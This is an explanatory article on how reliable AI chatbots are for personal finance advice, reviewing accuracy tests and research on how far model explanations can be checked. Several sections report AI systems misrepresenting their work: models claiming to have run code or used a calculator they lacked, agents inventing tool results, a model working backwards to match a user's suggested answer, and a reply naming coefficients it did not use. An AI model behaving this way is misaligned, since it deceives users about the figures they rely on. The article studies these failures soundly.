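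The chatbots did badly on current savings rates, and some of the accounts they recommended did not exist. Wilson also asked about travel insurance for existing medical conditions, deliberately leaving out that he was in Britain. ChatGPT and Gemini told him that insurers look back 60 to 180 days, and ChatGPT cited American websites. British insurers generally ask about conditions from at least the past two to five years. Someone who relied on the shorter period could fail to declare an illness and discover the mistake only when the insurer rejected a claim, much as Jain would predict.

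Wilson argues that even if only one user in 20 gets such an answer, the potential for harm is enormous because so many people use these tools. He may be right, but his examples show only that the errors happen, not how often. Investing Insiders, a financial education company, put 100 questions to AI tools and judged 56% of the answers correct, 27% misleading and 17% incorrect. Mitali Deypurkaystha, an AI strategist, told MoneyWeek that some of these failures were user error, and that anyone who asks for the current state pension will probably get citations from the government's website.

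### Better arithmetic, similar judgement

Newer models have mostly stopped making arithmetic mistakes. In *ChatGPT as a Financial Advisor*, Schlosky and Raskie (2025) gave ChatGPT-4o 21 fictional cases that an earlier study had given ChatGPT-3.5. They ran each case twice, once as written and once after a prompt describing the chatbot as a competent, caring adviser with a strong grasp of tax. They then repeated seven cases with ChatGPT-5.

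In one case, a couple each save $30,000 a year for 30 years at a 7% return, which gives them $5,667,647 at retirement. They then want a level income for 20 years, with their savings earning 4%, and $500,000 left for their heirs. They need to set aside only 500,000 / 1.04²⁰ = $228,193 for the heirs, because it will grow to $500,000 by then. The rest pays them $400,244.52 a year.

| Model and prompt | Yearly income given | Error |
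| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o, case as written | $171,727.00 | $228,517.52 |
| ChatGPT-4o, adviser prompt | $380,267.11 | $19,977.41 |
| ChatGPT-5, case as written | $400,265 | $20.48 |
| ChatGPT-5, adviser prompt | $400,246 | $1.48 |

ChatGPT-4o did not show how it calculated the $171,727, but counting only one spouse's savings and subtracting the full $500,000 at retirement gives the same figure to the nearest dollar. The model therefore probably did the arithmetic correctly but solved the wrong problem. With the adviser prompt, it counted both spouses' savings but still subtracted the full $500,000, which lowers the income by $20,000 a year. Rounding accounts for the rest of the difference.

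Schlosky and Raskie picked the seven cases because ChatGPT-4o had not done particularly well on them, so rerunning them would probably have given better results even with the same model. Only two of the seven were numerical. Still, a drop from $19,977 to $1.48 is hard to attribute to luck.

The quality of the advice changed much less. In another case, a couple find $500,000 in cash and jewellery in the walls of their house, keep $50,000 for emergencies and put the rest into index funds. ChatGPT-4o's answer treated the find as theirs to keep. ChatGPT-5's answer began with a warning to check that they had a legal claim to it, which is an improvement. But with the adviser prompt, its answer recommended setting aside 35–40% for taxes and also praised the couple for investing $450,000, which left far too little for the tax. Both models' answers also referred to the couple's children, although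 the case doesn't mention any.

The adviser prompt could even make a reply worse. Without the prompt, ChatGPT-4o said clearly that a salesman who had secretly marked up invoices for 20 years was breaking the law. With it, ChatGPT-4o wrote only that this "could be considered embezzlement". In Gies College of Business' *From ChatGPT-3.5 to 4.0* (2026), Sterling Raskie, a certified financial planner, worries that clients would take the softer wording to mean they might not have broken the law.

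Sound advice can also differ from one chatbot to another. In a study published in the Journal of Financial Planning in June 2026, University of Georgia researchers gave seven chatbots three scenarios, changing only the race and gender of the person described. Peat (2026), in *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*, reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans. Meta AI steered women towards portfolios with fewer shares. All seven chatbots recommended withdrawing 4% of savings a year in retirement, the rule GPT-5.2 relied on in the lifetime simulation.

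Claude recommended an emergency fund of $37,500 no matter who was asking, about $10,000 more than the average of the others. The person in the scenario earned $100,000, so this is four and a half months of gross pay, midway between the usual three and six months. It is also six months of spending at $75,000 a year, and a reader can't tell from the figure alone which calculation, if either, produced it.

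The Georgia researchers considered the advice sound overall, so their study shows inconsistency but gives no error rate. Some of the differences between groups may be due to chance, since a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. But a user who sees only one answer can't tell that another chatbot would have given a figure $10,000 lower.

### Saturn's test of 18 models

The largest of these tests is *Artificial Authority* (2026) from Saturn, which sells AI software to financial advice firms. Each of 18 models answered 121 questions on British pensions, tax, debt and savings five times, for a total of 10,890 answers. According to Mint, Saturn commissioned the work in July 2026 and gave the testing to an experienced paraplanner, someone who does research and prepares reports for financial advisers.

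*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports the study's main results, which exclude one retired model. An answer passed only if it contained every figure, deadline, rule and warning that a qualified adviser would consider essential.

| Models and questions | Answers that passed |
| --- | --- |
| All 17 current models | 43% |
| Easy questions (general knowledge, no calculation) | 54% |
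| Hard questions (several interacting tax rules, exact figures) | 12% |
| Paid models | 51% |
| Free models | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, the best model | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, hard questions only | 33% |
| ChatGPT-5.6 Luna (max), the best free model | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, the worst free model | 18% |

Some models failed 99% of the hard questions, as Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) reported.

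Several of the mistakes could have cost users a lot of money. Claude Haiku 4.5 got a pension rule wrong, which could have left a saver with a £17,500 tax charge. Another reply included a made-up rule that graduates can stop repaying their student loans if they move abroad. Moving could in fact raise their monthly payments, according to Tom's Guide's *AI could be costing you money*. A Gemini model wrongly told a borrower that a mortgage payment holiday would not affect their credit score. The models rarely flagged uncertainty, and the wrong answers sounded just like the right ones.

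But "57% wrong" doesn't mean that 57% of the answers contained a false statement. Randall gives the reasons as shares of all failures, so multiplying each share by 57% gives a rough share of all answers.

| Reason for failing | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left out a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10% |
| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% | 21% |
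| Invented a rule | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Used an out-of-date rule | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Other reasons | 36.1% | 21% |

A marker who forgave every omission would have failed about 25% of the answers instead of 57%, but some omissions are as bad as false statements. When asked which debts to pay off first, a free model recommended starting with the one with the highest interest rate. This order minimizes interest, but the reply didn't mention that unpaid rent or council tax can have far worse consequences than an unpaid credit card balance, including the loss of a home.

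All-or-nothing marking also gives low scores to fairly good answers. If a model includes each required item 90% of the time, independently of the others, it passes 53% of six-item questions and 12% of twenty-item questions. These pass rates are close to Saturn's results for easy and hard questions, although that could easily be a coincidence.

Saturn benefits if people distrust general-purpose chatbots, because its customers are more than 750 firms that give human advice. It published the report in September, the same month it was due to launch a new product for such firms. Saturn's commercial interest doesn't show that the marks are wrong, and the student-loan error is real regardless of who found it. That interest matters more for the headline number, which depends on what Saturn's marker considered essential. Independent markers could check this by grading the same answers.

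### Which errors newer models have reduced

The mistakes in these tests fall into four groups, though some belong to more than one.

| Kind of error | Example | What would reveal it | Change in newer models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic, including a badly set-up sum | $3,700 + $200 = $4,900 | Redoing the calculation | Large improvement |
| Outdated or invented rules | Student-loan payments that stop abroad | An official source | Still happens, trend unclear |
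| Omitted warnings | Debt advice that ignores unpaid rent | Knowing what should be there | Some improvement |
| Missing facts about the user | American insurance rules for a British traveller | A question the chatbot didn't ask | Little clear improvement |

The evidence for the last column is patchy. It is best for arithmetic, where Schlosky and Raskie gave an older and a newer model the same problem. For warnings, ChatGPT-5 raised the question of who owned the hidden cash. But neither ChatGPT-4o nor ChatGPT-5 discussed capital gains or gift taxes in the case of a 90-year-old who made $5 million from options trading and gave his grandson $1 million. CNews reports that newer models did markedly better than older ones in Saturn's test, but does not say which errors they avoided.

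The group of errors that improved most was also the easiest for users to catch. Noticing that $3,700 plus $200 is not $4,900 takes no financial knowledge, but a user has to know that gift tax exists to notice a missing warning about it. If this pattern holds, the remaining errors will be harder to notice, which supports Jain's argument even as the models improve.

Defenders of AI advice reply that most of these tests used models that have since been replaced, which is a good reason not to treat the March 2025 scores as describing today's chatbots. The objection is less convincing against Saturn's test, which included Claude Opus 5. That model still failed 39% of the time under strict marking. Many people use free versions, so the 37% pass rate for free models may be closer to what they get than the best model's 61%.

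### How human advisers would do on the same questions

None of the error rates comes with a comparable rate for human advisers. Schlosky and Raskie acknowledge that they had no human answers to their cases and relied on their own expert judgement for the comparison. At Which?, money specialists marked the AI replies but did not answer the questions themselves. A 57% failure rate would look less alarming if qualified advisers, marked the same way, failed 40% of the time.

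A King's Business School study compared language models with human advisers, though only on investment portfolios. Most of the models recommended more cautious portfolios than the advisers did, but this reduced long-term volatility only slightly. According to King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), the difference could cost an investor up to £42,000 over 20 years for every £100,000 invested, although the advisers' fees erased much of their advantage. An overcautious portfolio is also hard to recognise as an error, because the account still grows and the investor never sees the larger balance they could have had.

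Going to a professional doesn't always avoid chatbot mistakes either. Randall mentions a warning from Macabacus, which makes software for finance teams, that most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error. Macabacus has products to sell, and its claim doesn't show how often such errors reach clients. But a fair comparison with advisers would have to test them as they now work, with access to the same chatbots as their clients and enough time to check the answers.

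## The case for relying only on figures that can be recalculated

One view is that people should rely only on verifiable figures, which someone else can recalculate. Defenders of AI financial advice point to how much better off most users would be, and critics point to how many answers are wrong, but a saver can't use either point to check whether the $936,464 on the screen is right. On this view, people should trust a record of the calculation, which anyone can test, and give no weight to the chatbot's own explanation of how it reached the figure, because that explanation can be false.

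### A right answer with a false explanation

Some of the evidence comes from Anthropic's research on its own Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the model's internal steps on prompts such as 36 + 59. One set of steps estimated the answer (somewhere near 92), while another worked out only its last digit (a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5). Together they gave 95.

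The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the model had not used it. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learns to do sums and to explain them in different ways. It learns to explain them by imitating explanations in its training text, which doesn't give it any insight into how it does them itself.

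The false explanation did no harm there, since 95 is correct. In another test, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, but it didn't have one. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation, so it was probably guessing. When they told the model that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4, it changed its method. Its next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8, although the true value is about 0.755. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the working changed to match. A saver who asks "I make it about a million, is that right?" could presumably get working that arrives at a million in the same way.

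These examples show that false explanations happen, but not how often. The researchers traced a simplified copy of the model, and the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In another example, where the model found the square root of 0.64, its written steps did match its internal ones. Anthropic says it doesn't understand how its models do most of what they do, so a user can hardly expect to know whether the explanation they are reading matches the model's internal steps.

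A reader can often check an answer without knowing whether the model calculated it, remembered it or guessed it. For example, finding the rent-to-own television's interest rate of 13.85% a month takes trial and error, but checking it takes only a simple spreadsheet. The spreadsheet starts with the $999.99 price, then adds 13.85% interest and subtracts the $175.50 payment each month for 12 months. The debt ends within 18 cents of zero, and the difference comes from rounding the rate. At the 110.6% a year that DeepSeek gave, the customer would have overpaid by about $700 by the end.

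### Claims to have run code

Explanations matter more when a reader can't easily redo the work, as with a long program. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025) reports tests of an OpenAI model by Transluce, a non-profit research lab. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, but it often claimed that it had run code, occasionally on a laptop of its own. In one conversation it gave a large number that it said it had tested with a program and found to be prime. The number wasn't prime, and when the user pointed this out, the model blamed a copying mistake.

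In its own tests, OpenAI found that o3 tended to make more correct claims and more false claims than its predecessor, o1. OpenAI no longer has o3 in production, so evidence from newer models is more useful.

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 436 problems from 13 textbooks on the atmosphere and environment. For each problem, the model had to write a short program, which an interpreter then ran. Only the interpreter's output counted as the answer, so a model got no credit for a calculation that didn't run. The output had to be within 5% of the correct value. The best configuration, GPT-5.5 with reasoning, got 97.6% right, and the weakest of the 16 main configurations got 41.1%.

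The researchers confirmed ten cases of completely fabricated execution. Eight came from two versions of ClimateGPT, a model adapted for climate questions that solved at most 3.1% of the problems when it had to write code. The other two came from Qwen-3.6-27B, another small model. The 16 main configurations answered every problem three times, for a total of about 21,000 answers, so fabricated execution was very rare here. The researchers found none in the leading models, but their scan relied on the wording of the replies and could have missed false claims phrased unusually.

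The leading models' answers did contain a less obvious kind of false claim. One problem was to calculate how a plume of pollution would spread, using Turner's published coefficients. According to GPT-5.5's answer, its program used them, but the program actually contained Briggs's coefficients. The program did run, so checking only that a calculation had been executed would have missed the mismatch. The financial equivalent is a reply in which the text gives a 5% return but the program contains `r = 0.07`.

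Requiring code had little effect on accuracy. Among models that could write working programs, scores with and without code differed by at most about 3 percentage points. Code helped most with problems that need repeated trial and error, where models working in text often stopped after one round. Finding the television's interest rate is a problem of this type. The stronger reason to require code is that someone else can read the program and see what it did, including whether it used the wrong coefficients.

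### Why one study found much higher rates

Fabrication was far more common in a test of agents, which are models connected to tools such as a calendar or a database. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) studied 13 agents on simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tasks. The agents reported a tool's result without having run any tool in 0% of runs for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B and up to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These are minimum figures, because Gurram's rule for detecting fabrication missed about a third of the cases that an AI judge flagged.

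Much of this came from the test software. An agent was supposed to request a tool, wait for the result and then answer. But if it wrote the request and a final answer together, the software took the answer and never ran the tool. This accounted for 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model got no tool result. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software but in 93.5% with the standard tool-calling interface. The rates therefore depend on the software as well as the model, and the same model could do much better or worse in another product.

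The study also shows that judging only the answer can mislead a reader. Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4% under a crude method that looked for words shared with a reference text. When Gurram then checked which tools had run, what they had returned and whether the answer matched, the score on the same tasks fell to 5.6%. The model had run no tool in 94% of the tasks, but the crude method accepted its answers because they named the right city or event.

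Gurram, the paper's sole author, withdrew several claims from earlier versions after finding that the scoring had not measured what it was supposed to. The new method held up better when checked, since it matched the simulated tools' actual output in 16 of its 18 disagreements with human markers, but the exact percentages still call for some caution.

### When a tool runs but returns nothing useful

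A tool can also run but return an unusable result. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool and made the result unusable. In one of their examples, a user asks for a bank balance and the tool returns "#Zx!!". An honest reply would be that the account service returned something unreadable, while a fabricated one might be "The current balance is $4,182.30."

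Under instructions like those a business might give its chatbot, 14.1% of replies were dishonest, meaning they contained a value the tool had not supplied or a made-up reason for withholding the value. The rate depended heavily on whether the tool's output showed that it had failed.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies |
| --- | --- |
| An error or timeout message | 0% |
| "OK", but cut off before the value | 3.5% |
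| "OK", but no data | 8.1% |
| "OK", but without the field needed | 14.0% |
| "OK", but with an outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| "OK", but with a garbled value | 23.3% |
| "OK", but with the value redacted | 45.3% |

Some of these replies are obviously wrong. The study counts "The current balance is #Zx!!" as a fabrication because it presents the garbled text as the answer, so the share of replies that could mislead a user is probably lower than the share counted as fabrications. Replies that treat missing data as zero are more worrying, because a loan balance of zero looks normal.

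Dishonest replies fell from 14.1% to 0.87% when the researchers told the model to write a line before each answer stating whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED". They think this worked because it gave the model something it was allowed to write instead of an answer. None of the nine agent-building frameworks they examined included instructions for what a model should do when a tool fails.

Most of these results come from one model and simulated tools. Another Google model did the labelling, and a person checked only 30 of its labels. Three other models also fabricated, and the smaller ones did so more often.

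### How far these results apply to questions about money

None of these studies tested a consumer finance product, and many of the models are older than the ones people now use, so we can't tell from them how often ChatGPT or Claude invents a calculation about someone's pension. Based on Ran and colleagues' results, completely fabricated execution could well be rare in the best models, but even a rare failure affects many people when hundreds of millions ask about money.

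The way these failures arise does carry over to personal finance. A model can write "I ran the numbers" without having run a program, whether the question is about a mortgage or the weather, because it produces that sentence in the same way as any other. The results on failed tools are also more relevant than they look, because banking was one of the 16 areas that Sethi and colleagues tested, and ChatGPT's finance feature depends on balances that another company's software retrieves. If that software returned last month's balance marked as current, the model would have to detect the error by itself.

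The studies make checking look easier than it would be for people's own financial questions, partly because Ran and colleagues kept only problems with a single correct answer and all the necessary inputs. People asking about their finances usually leave inputs out, as the survey prompts in the lifetime simulation did, so the model has to fill the gaps with assumptions. If the record omitted those assumptions, a user could repeat the arithmetic without seeing what it depends on.

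### What a checkable answer contains

To make a figure recalculable, a chatbot and the software around it would need to do five things:

1. List every input and where it came from.
2. State the formula, including choices such as how to turn a yearly return into a monthly one.
3. Run the formula as a program and keep the program with its output.
4. Take each figure in the reply from that output, so that the model never types a result from memory.
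5. Let the user change an input and run it again.

For the retirement question, the list of inputs could look like this:

| Input | Value | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Savings now | $200,000 | Supplied by the user |
| Monthly deposit | $1,000 | Supplied by the user |
| Years | 20 | Supplied by the user |
| Yearly return after inflation | 5% | Assumed |
| Deposits rise with prices | Yes | Assumed |

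The program can take its inputs by name, which makes it easier to compare with the list:

```
def balance(savings, deposit, years, r):
    m = (1 + r)**(1/12) - 1
    growth = (1 + r)**years
    return savings*growth + deposit*(growth - 1)/m

print(round(balance(200000, 1000, 20, 0.05)))
```

It prints 936464. The reply can then round this to "about $936,000", but it can't turn it into "nearly a million".

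The fourth step is easy to neglect because a reply can contain a real calculation next to figures with no calculation behind them. In OpenAI's sample exchange about saving more money, the estimated savings didn't follow from the spending totals beside them. Under this rule, the software would have had to calculate each saving from those totals.

### Software that ties numbers to their sources

Some researchers have built systems that enforce parts of this list. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) proposes a way to handle the fourth step. The model attaches each number to a specific claim in a trusted source, and separate software compares the two before the reader sees anything. If they don't match, the software blocks, flags or corrects the number.

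In this design, the software, rather than the model, determines whether a number passes by comparing it with its source. It would catch a model that miscopied $936,464 as $963,464, however confident the model was. But an accurate copy of a wrong figure would still pass.

*PEN-STACK* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes a more complete system, built for planning how to insert genes into human DNA. A language model calls the system's 22 tools, and each tool returns its result with the source, the uncertainty and a description of the situations the tool covers. For requests outside those situations, it returns a "known-unknown" instead of a number. In a financial version, a balance might come with the bank's name and the date, while a request for the return on shares over the next 20 years would produce a known-unknown that the user has to fill with an assumption.

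The researchers tested three models on 40 goals, each of which required six quantities that only a tool could supply.

| Condition | Quantities fabricated, out of 240 per model |
| --- | --- |
| No tools, ordinary prompt | 97.1% to 100% |
| No tools, with instructions not to fabricate | 0, 0 and 5 |
| With the tools | 0 for all three models |

The instructions worked nearly as well as the tools. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues argue that the instructions still offer no guarantee, because 0 out of 240 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%, and nobody knows in advance which models will ignore them. With the tools, the two larger models obtained 81% and 84% of the required quantities. The smallest invented nothing but obtained only 27%. A finance chatbot built this way might frustrate users with blanks where they expected numbers, but a blank is much safer than an invented pension forecast.

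A spreadsheet is the most familiar kind of record for ordinary users. Hiro, an AI personal finance app, had a spreadsheet view that let people check its figures. Each result in a spreadsheet can sit in a cell with its formula, so anyone can type in a new deposit and watch the total change. If the software pastes in finished numbers instead of live formulas, the sheet looks the same but the total stays at $936,464 whatever the user types.

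### Changing one input

Most chatbots don't provide such a record, but a user can still test a figure by asking again with one input changed. Suppose the saver asks what happens if the monthly deposit rises from $1,000 to $1,200, with the return still at 5%. The deposits rise by a fifth, so the part of the total that comes from them must too. That part was $405,804, so the total must rise by $81,161, to $1,017,625.

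Many replies give only the total and don't show how much came from deposits. The user can then ask for the totals at $1,200 and $1,400 a month. The two increases should be equal, because each extra $200 a month grows the same way. The total at $1,400 is $1,098,786, again an increase of $81,161. But a chatbot that guesses could pass this check by luck. If it answers "around $900,000", "around $1 million" and "around $1.1 million", the increases are equal but all three figures are wrong.

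A different increase doesn't always mean a mistake. It may reveal an assumption.

| How the chatbot did the calculation | Increase in the total |
| --- | --- |
| 5% return, as in the list of inputs | $81,161 |
| 5% return, with the yearly rate divided by 12 | $82,207 |
| 5% return, deposits stay fixed while prices rise 2.5% a year | $66,523 |
| 3% return | $65,371 |
| 7% return | $101,507 |
| Extra deposits added up with no growth | $48,000 |

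If a reply stated a 5% return but gave an increase of $101,507, that would suggest the calculation used 7%, much as GPT-5.5 named one set of coefficients and used another. The test is better at detecting an error than at identifying its cause. For example, the increases for a 3% return and for fixed deposits differ by only about $1,150, so rounded totals would hide the difference.

The user should ask in a new conversation if possible, and repeat all the inputs, including the 5%. In the same conversation, the earlier total is part of the model's input, and the model may add a suitable amount to it instead of recalculating. The two answers would then be consistent even if the first was wrong.

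A pass is evidence that the deposits grow at the stated rate for the stated time. It doesn't show that the chatbot ran a program, because careful written-out arithmetic gives the same increase. It also doesn't show that savings will earn 5% or that the chatbot has the right starting balance. If the chatbot misread $200,000 as $20,000, the total would be $458,870, and the higher deposit would still add $81,161. Adding $10,000 to the starting balance wouldn't expose the mistake either, because that raises the total by $26,533 whatever the balance is.

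To catch a misread balance, the user can ask for the total with no deposits and no growth, which should be $200,000. With the usual deposits and no growth, the total should be $440,000, the sum of everything paid in. The short program above fails this second test because it divides by zero when the return is 0% and stops with an error. A careful programmer would handle that case separately.

The equal-steps test works because the total changes in a straight line with the deposit, but taxes and benefits often don't change that way with income. An extra $1,000 of income can push someone into a higher tax band or end their right to a benefit, so two equal pay rises may correctly produce unequal increases in take-home pay. Comparing the answer with an official calculator is safer for those questions.

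### Correct calculations that give bad advice

The main objection to this view is that a calculation can run without errors and still mislead. The misread balance is one example, and there is some evidence that agents would not notice it. Gurram let each agent write its first tool request, then secretly changed one detail to a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In runs where every tool call worked normally, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. It was rare for an agent to notice that it had the weather for the wrong city and ask again. Automatic checks on the request's format could not catch the change, because Manchester is also a valid city.

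Rules can be wrong in the same way. When Which? gave the ISA allowance as £25,000 instead of £20,000, a chatbot could have written a program that correctly calculated the total from paying in £25,000 every year. Anyone who reran it would have got the same total, but a saver who followed it would have gone over the limit.

A model can also choose the wrong calculation. Ran and colleagues tested this with trap questions, in which they changed one condition of a textbook problem so that the usual method no longer worked. The weakest configuration failed 36% of the traps based on problems it could normally solve, and the strongest failed 3%. In the clearest case, seven of the nine configurations applied the usual method and gave exactly the wrong answer the researchers had predicted. The researchers conclude that the leading models' main remaining weakness is judging which method fits, more than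 calculating.

Financial advice has standard methods, such as the 4% ceiling that GPT-5.2 applied to retirement withdrawals at any age. A program that multiplies savings by 0.04 would pass any test of its arithmetic, but the test would not show whether 4% suits a retiree who is 65 or one who is 85.

Supporters can reply that at least some of these mistakes are much easier to find in a record than in a reply that gives only the final figure. A reader can check "ISA allowance: £25,000" on the government's website in a minute, and can ask why the withdrawal rate is listed as 4%. But someone has to read the record and know enough to question it.

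The reply is weaker when the chatbot leaves something out. If it overlooks unpaid rent that should come before the credit card, or a spouse whose poor health changes when to claim Social Security, the record has no line to check. Omissions made up more than half of the failures in Saturn's test of 18 models, and rerunning the calculations would not have revealed them.

Taken literally, the rule would also exclude some useful figures. Advice to keep three to six months of expenses in cash is a rule of thumb, and users can't recalculate the "three to six" from their own bank statements. Most people without savings would still be better off following that advice. The recalculation rule makes more sense for figures presented as specific to one person's finances, such as a retirement date or monthly pension income, because a wrong input can change the decision.

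## Whether people can tell a calculation from a guess

A saver who wants to rely only on calculated figures has to know which figures in a reply came from a calculation. People can easily confuse this ability with two others:

- *Noticing that a figure is wrong.* Someone who pays in $440,000 over 20 years should doubt a forecast of $9 million.
- *Knowing where a figure came from.* The saver knows whether a program returned the $936,464 or the model just wrote a plausible number.
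- *Judging the quality of advice.* The saver can tell whether putting $1,000 a month into shares suits them.

A person can have one of these abilities without the others. An accountant may spot a wrong tax allowance without knowing how the chatbot got it. A user who watched the program run knows where $458,870 came from, but may not notice that the program started with $20,000 instead of $200,000. Knowing the source is useful mainly because it shows what to check. If a program ran, the user can concentrate on the inputs and the method, but to check a guess, the user has to do the whole calculation.

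Researchers have mostly studied how people notice errors and judge advice. The six studies described below offer only indirect evidence, because none had participants judge whether a financial figure was calculated or guessed.

### Noticing a wrong answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked Americans to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations. GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence ranged from low to high, and the models got 50–63% of them right.

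The researchers measured discrimination using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

| Model | AUC of people reading its explanations | AUC of its internal probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
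| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.78 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities separated them much better, but chatbots don't normally show these probabilities to users. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy.

A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest replies gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People had more confidence in longer explanations, but the extra text didn't help them find errors. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest replies.

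These models are old, and most participants knew little about the subjects. When they overrode the model on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time. People asking about their own money at least know their salary and rent and can look things up.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, had 77 participants work with a GPT-4 chatbot instructed to include plausible errors. Participants could check its answers with a search engine on the same screen. The tasks were to rank 15 items by importance for survival, summarise a 700-word science article, and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The errors included false admission prices and places that weren't in Copenhagen. If a participant questioned an error, the chatbot defended it.

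For the summary and the trip, the researchers measured overreliance by the share of planted errors that ended up in the participant's work. For the ranking, they compared each participant's score with and without the chatbot. They also recorded clicks, scrolling and copying, and used software to group similar stretches of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Low overreliance | High overreliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
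| Starting the task | Read the task page carefully first | No matching pattern |
| Copying text | 1–3 times a minute, sometimes followed by edits | 5–6 times a minute, often whole paragraphs |
| Ranking the items | Read the chatbot's answer, then did the ranking on their own | Went back to the chatbot's answer for each item |
| Editing the summary | Small changes in specific places | Scrolled through and pasted long blocks |
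| Having doubts | No matching pattern | Hesitated, asked the chatbot, then accepted its answer |

The people who hesitated were right to doubt the answer, but they raised their doubts with the same chatbot that had made the error. This pattern comes from only nine participants. All of these findings are correlations, and people who read a task carefully may also know more about the subject, so copying their habits might not prevent errors.

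None of the tasks involved finance, but making a rough estimate first is a similar habit. A saver who knows they will pay in $440,000 can reject a forecast of $400,000 at any positive return, but this check won't show whether a forecast of $936,464 came from a program.

### Judging an adviser

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, recruited 64 people and analysed the results of 60. Each participant read about an invented investor, such as someone who wants steady dividends from well-established companies, and played that person. A chatbot built on Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, first interviewed them about their preferences. It then discussed four stocks with them, one at a time. Participants ranked the stocks by how much they wanted to invest in each.

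In the interviews, the chatbot captured 78% of the growth investor's preferences, the same as a human expert, and 82% of the cautious investor's, compared with the expert's 89%. It captured only 53% of the preferences of a risk-taking investor who looked for undervalued companies, compared with the expert's 89% and the 50% expected by chance. Some participants had confused terms such as "growth stock" and "value stock", and the chatbot sometimes recorded preferences that they had not expressed. The expert's scores come from only three interviews per type of investor.

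The researchers then compared each participant's ranking of the stocks with an expert's, using Spearman's rank correlation. With four stocks and no ties, this is

*ρ* = 1 − Σ*d*² / 10

where *d* is the difference between a stock's positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, swapping two neighbouring stocks gives 0.8, and reversing the whole order gives −1. Random rankings average 0.

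| Chatbot | Match with the expert (*ρ*) | Willingness to use it (out of 7) | Satisfaction (out of 7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not personalised | 0.11 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Personalised | 0.31 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Personalised, conscientious persona | 0.26 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Personalised, extroverted persona | 0.12 | 5.5 | 5.6 |

One group of participants compared a personalised chatbot with an ordinary one, and another group compared two personas. Personalisation helped when the interview had gone well (*ρ* = 0.48), but after a failed interview participants tended to prefer the wrong stocks (*ρ* = −0.23). Even so, they rated the personalised and ordinary chatbots similarly on six of seven questions, and rated the personalised one higher on whether it provided the financial knowledge they needed.

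The extroverted persona gave worse guidance, yet participants were more willing to use it. It spoke more positively and tended to overlook serious drawbacks of the stocks, while the conscientious persona expressed more uncertainty. Takayanagi and colleagues also report in their abstract that participants were more satisfied with the extroverted persona, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18).

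The paper doesn't report a significance test for the difference in guidance between the personas, and only 31 people took part in that comparison. Participants also judged advice for an invented investor and never found out how the stocks performed. The results suggest that people are poor judges of an adviser's quality, but the sample is too small to show that they can't tell good advisers from bad ones.

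### The same advice in three styles

*Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) tested the effect of style with a larger group. The 285 American participants each rated four pieces of advice. The eight scenarios included credit card debt, emergency savings and a large holding in one company's shares. For each scenario, the researchers generated an AI-style answer with GPT-5.3 Instant, checked it, and rewrote it by hand in the styles of a certified financial planner and an online community, keeping the same facts, figures and recommendation.

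Some participants saw a correct label naming the source, some saw a false one and some saw no label. The table gives the effects of style and label in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings varied.

| Comparison | Trust | Intended reliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert style instead of AI style | +0.19 | +0.17 |
| Community style instead of AI style | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
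| Expert label instead of no label | +0.18 (not significant) | +0.21 |
| Community label instead of no label | +0.15 (not significant) | +0.19 |

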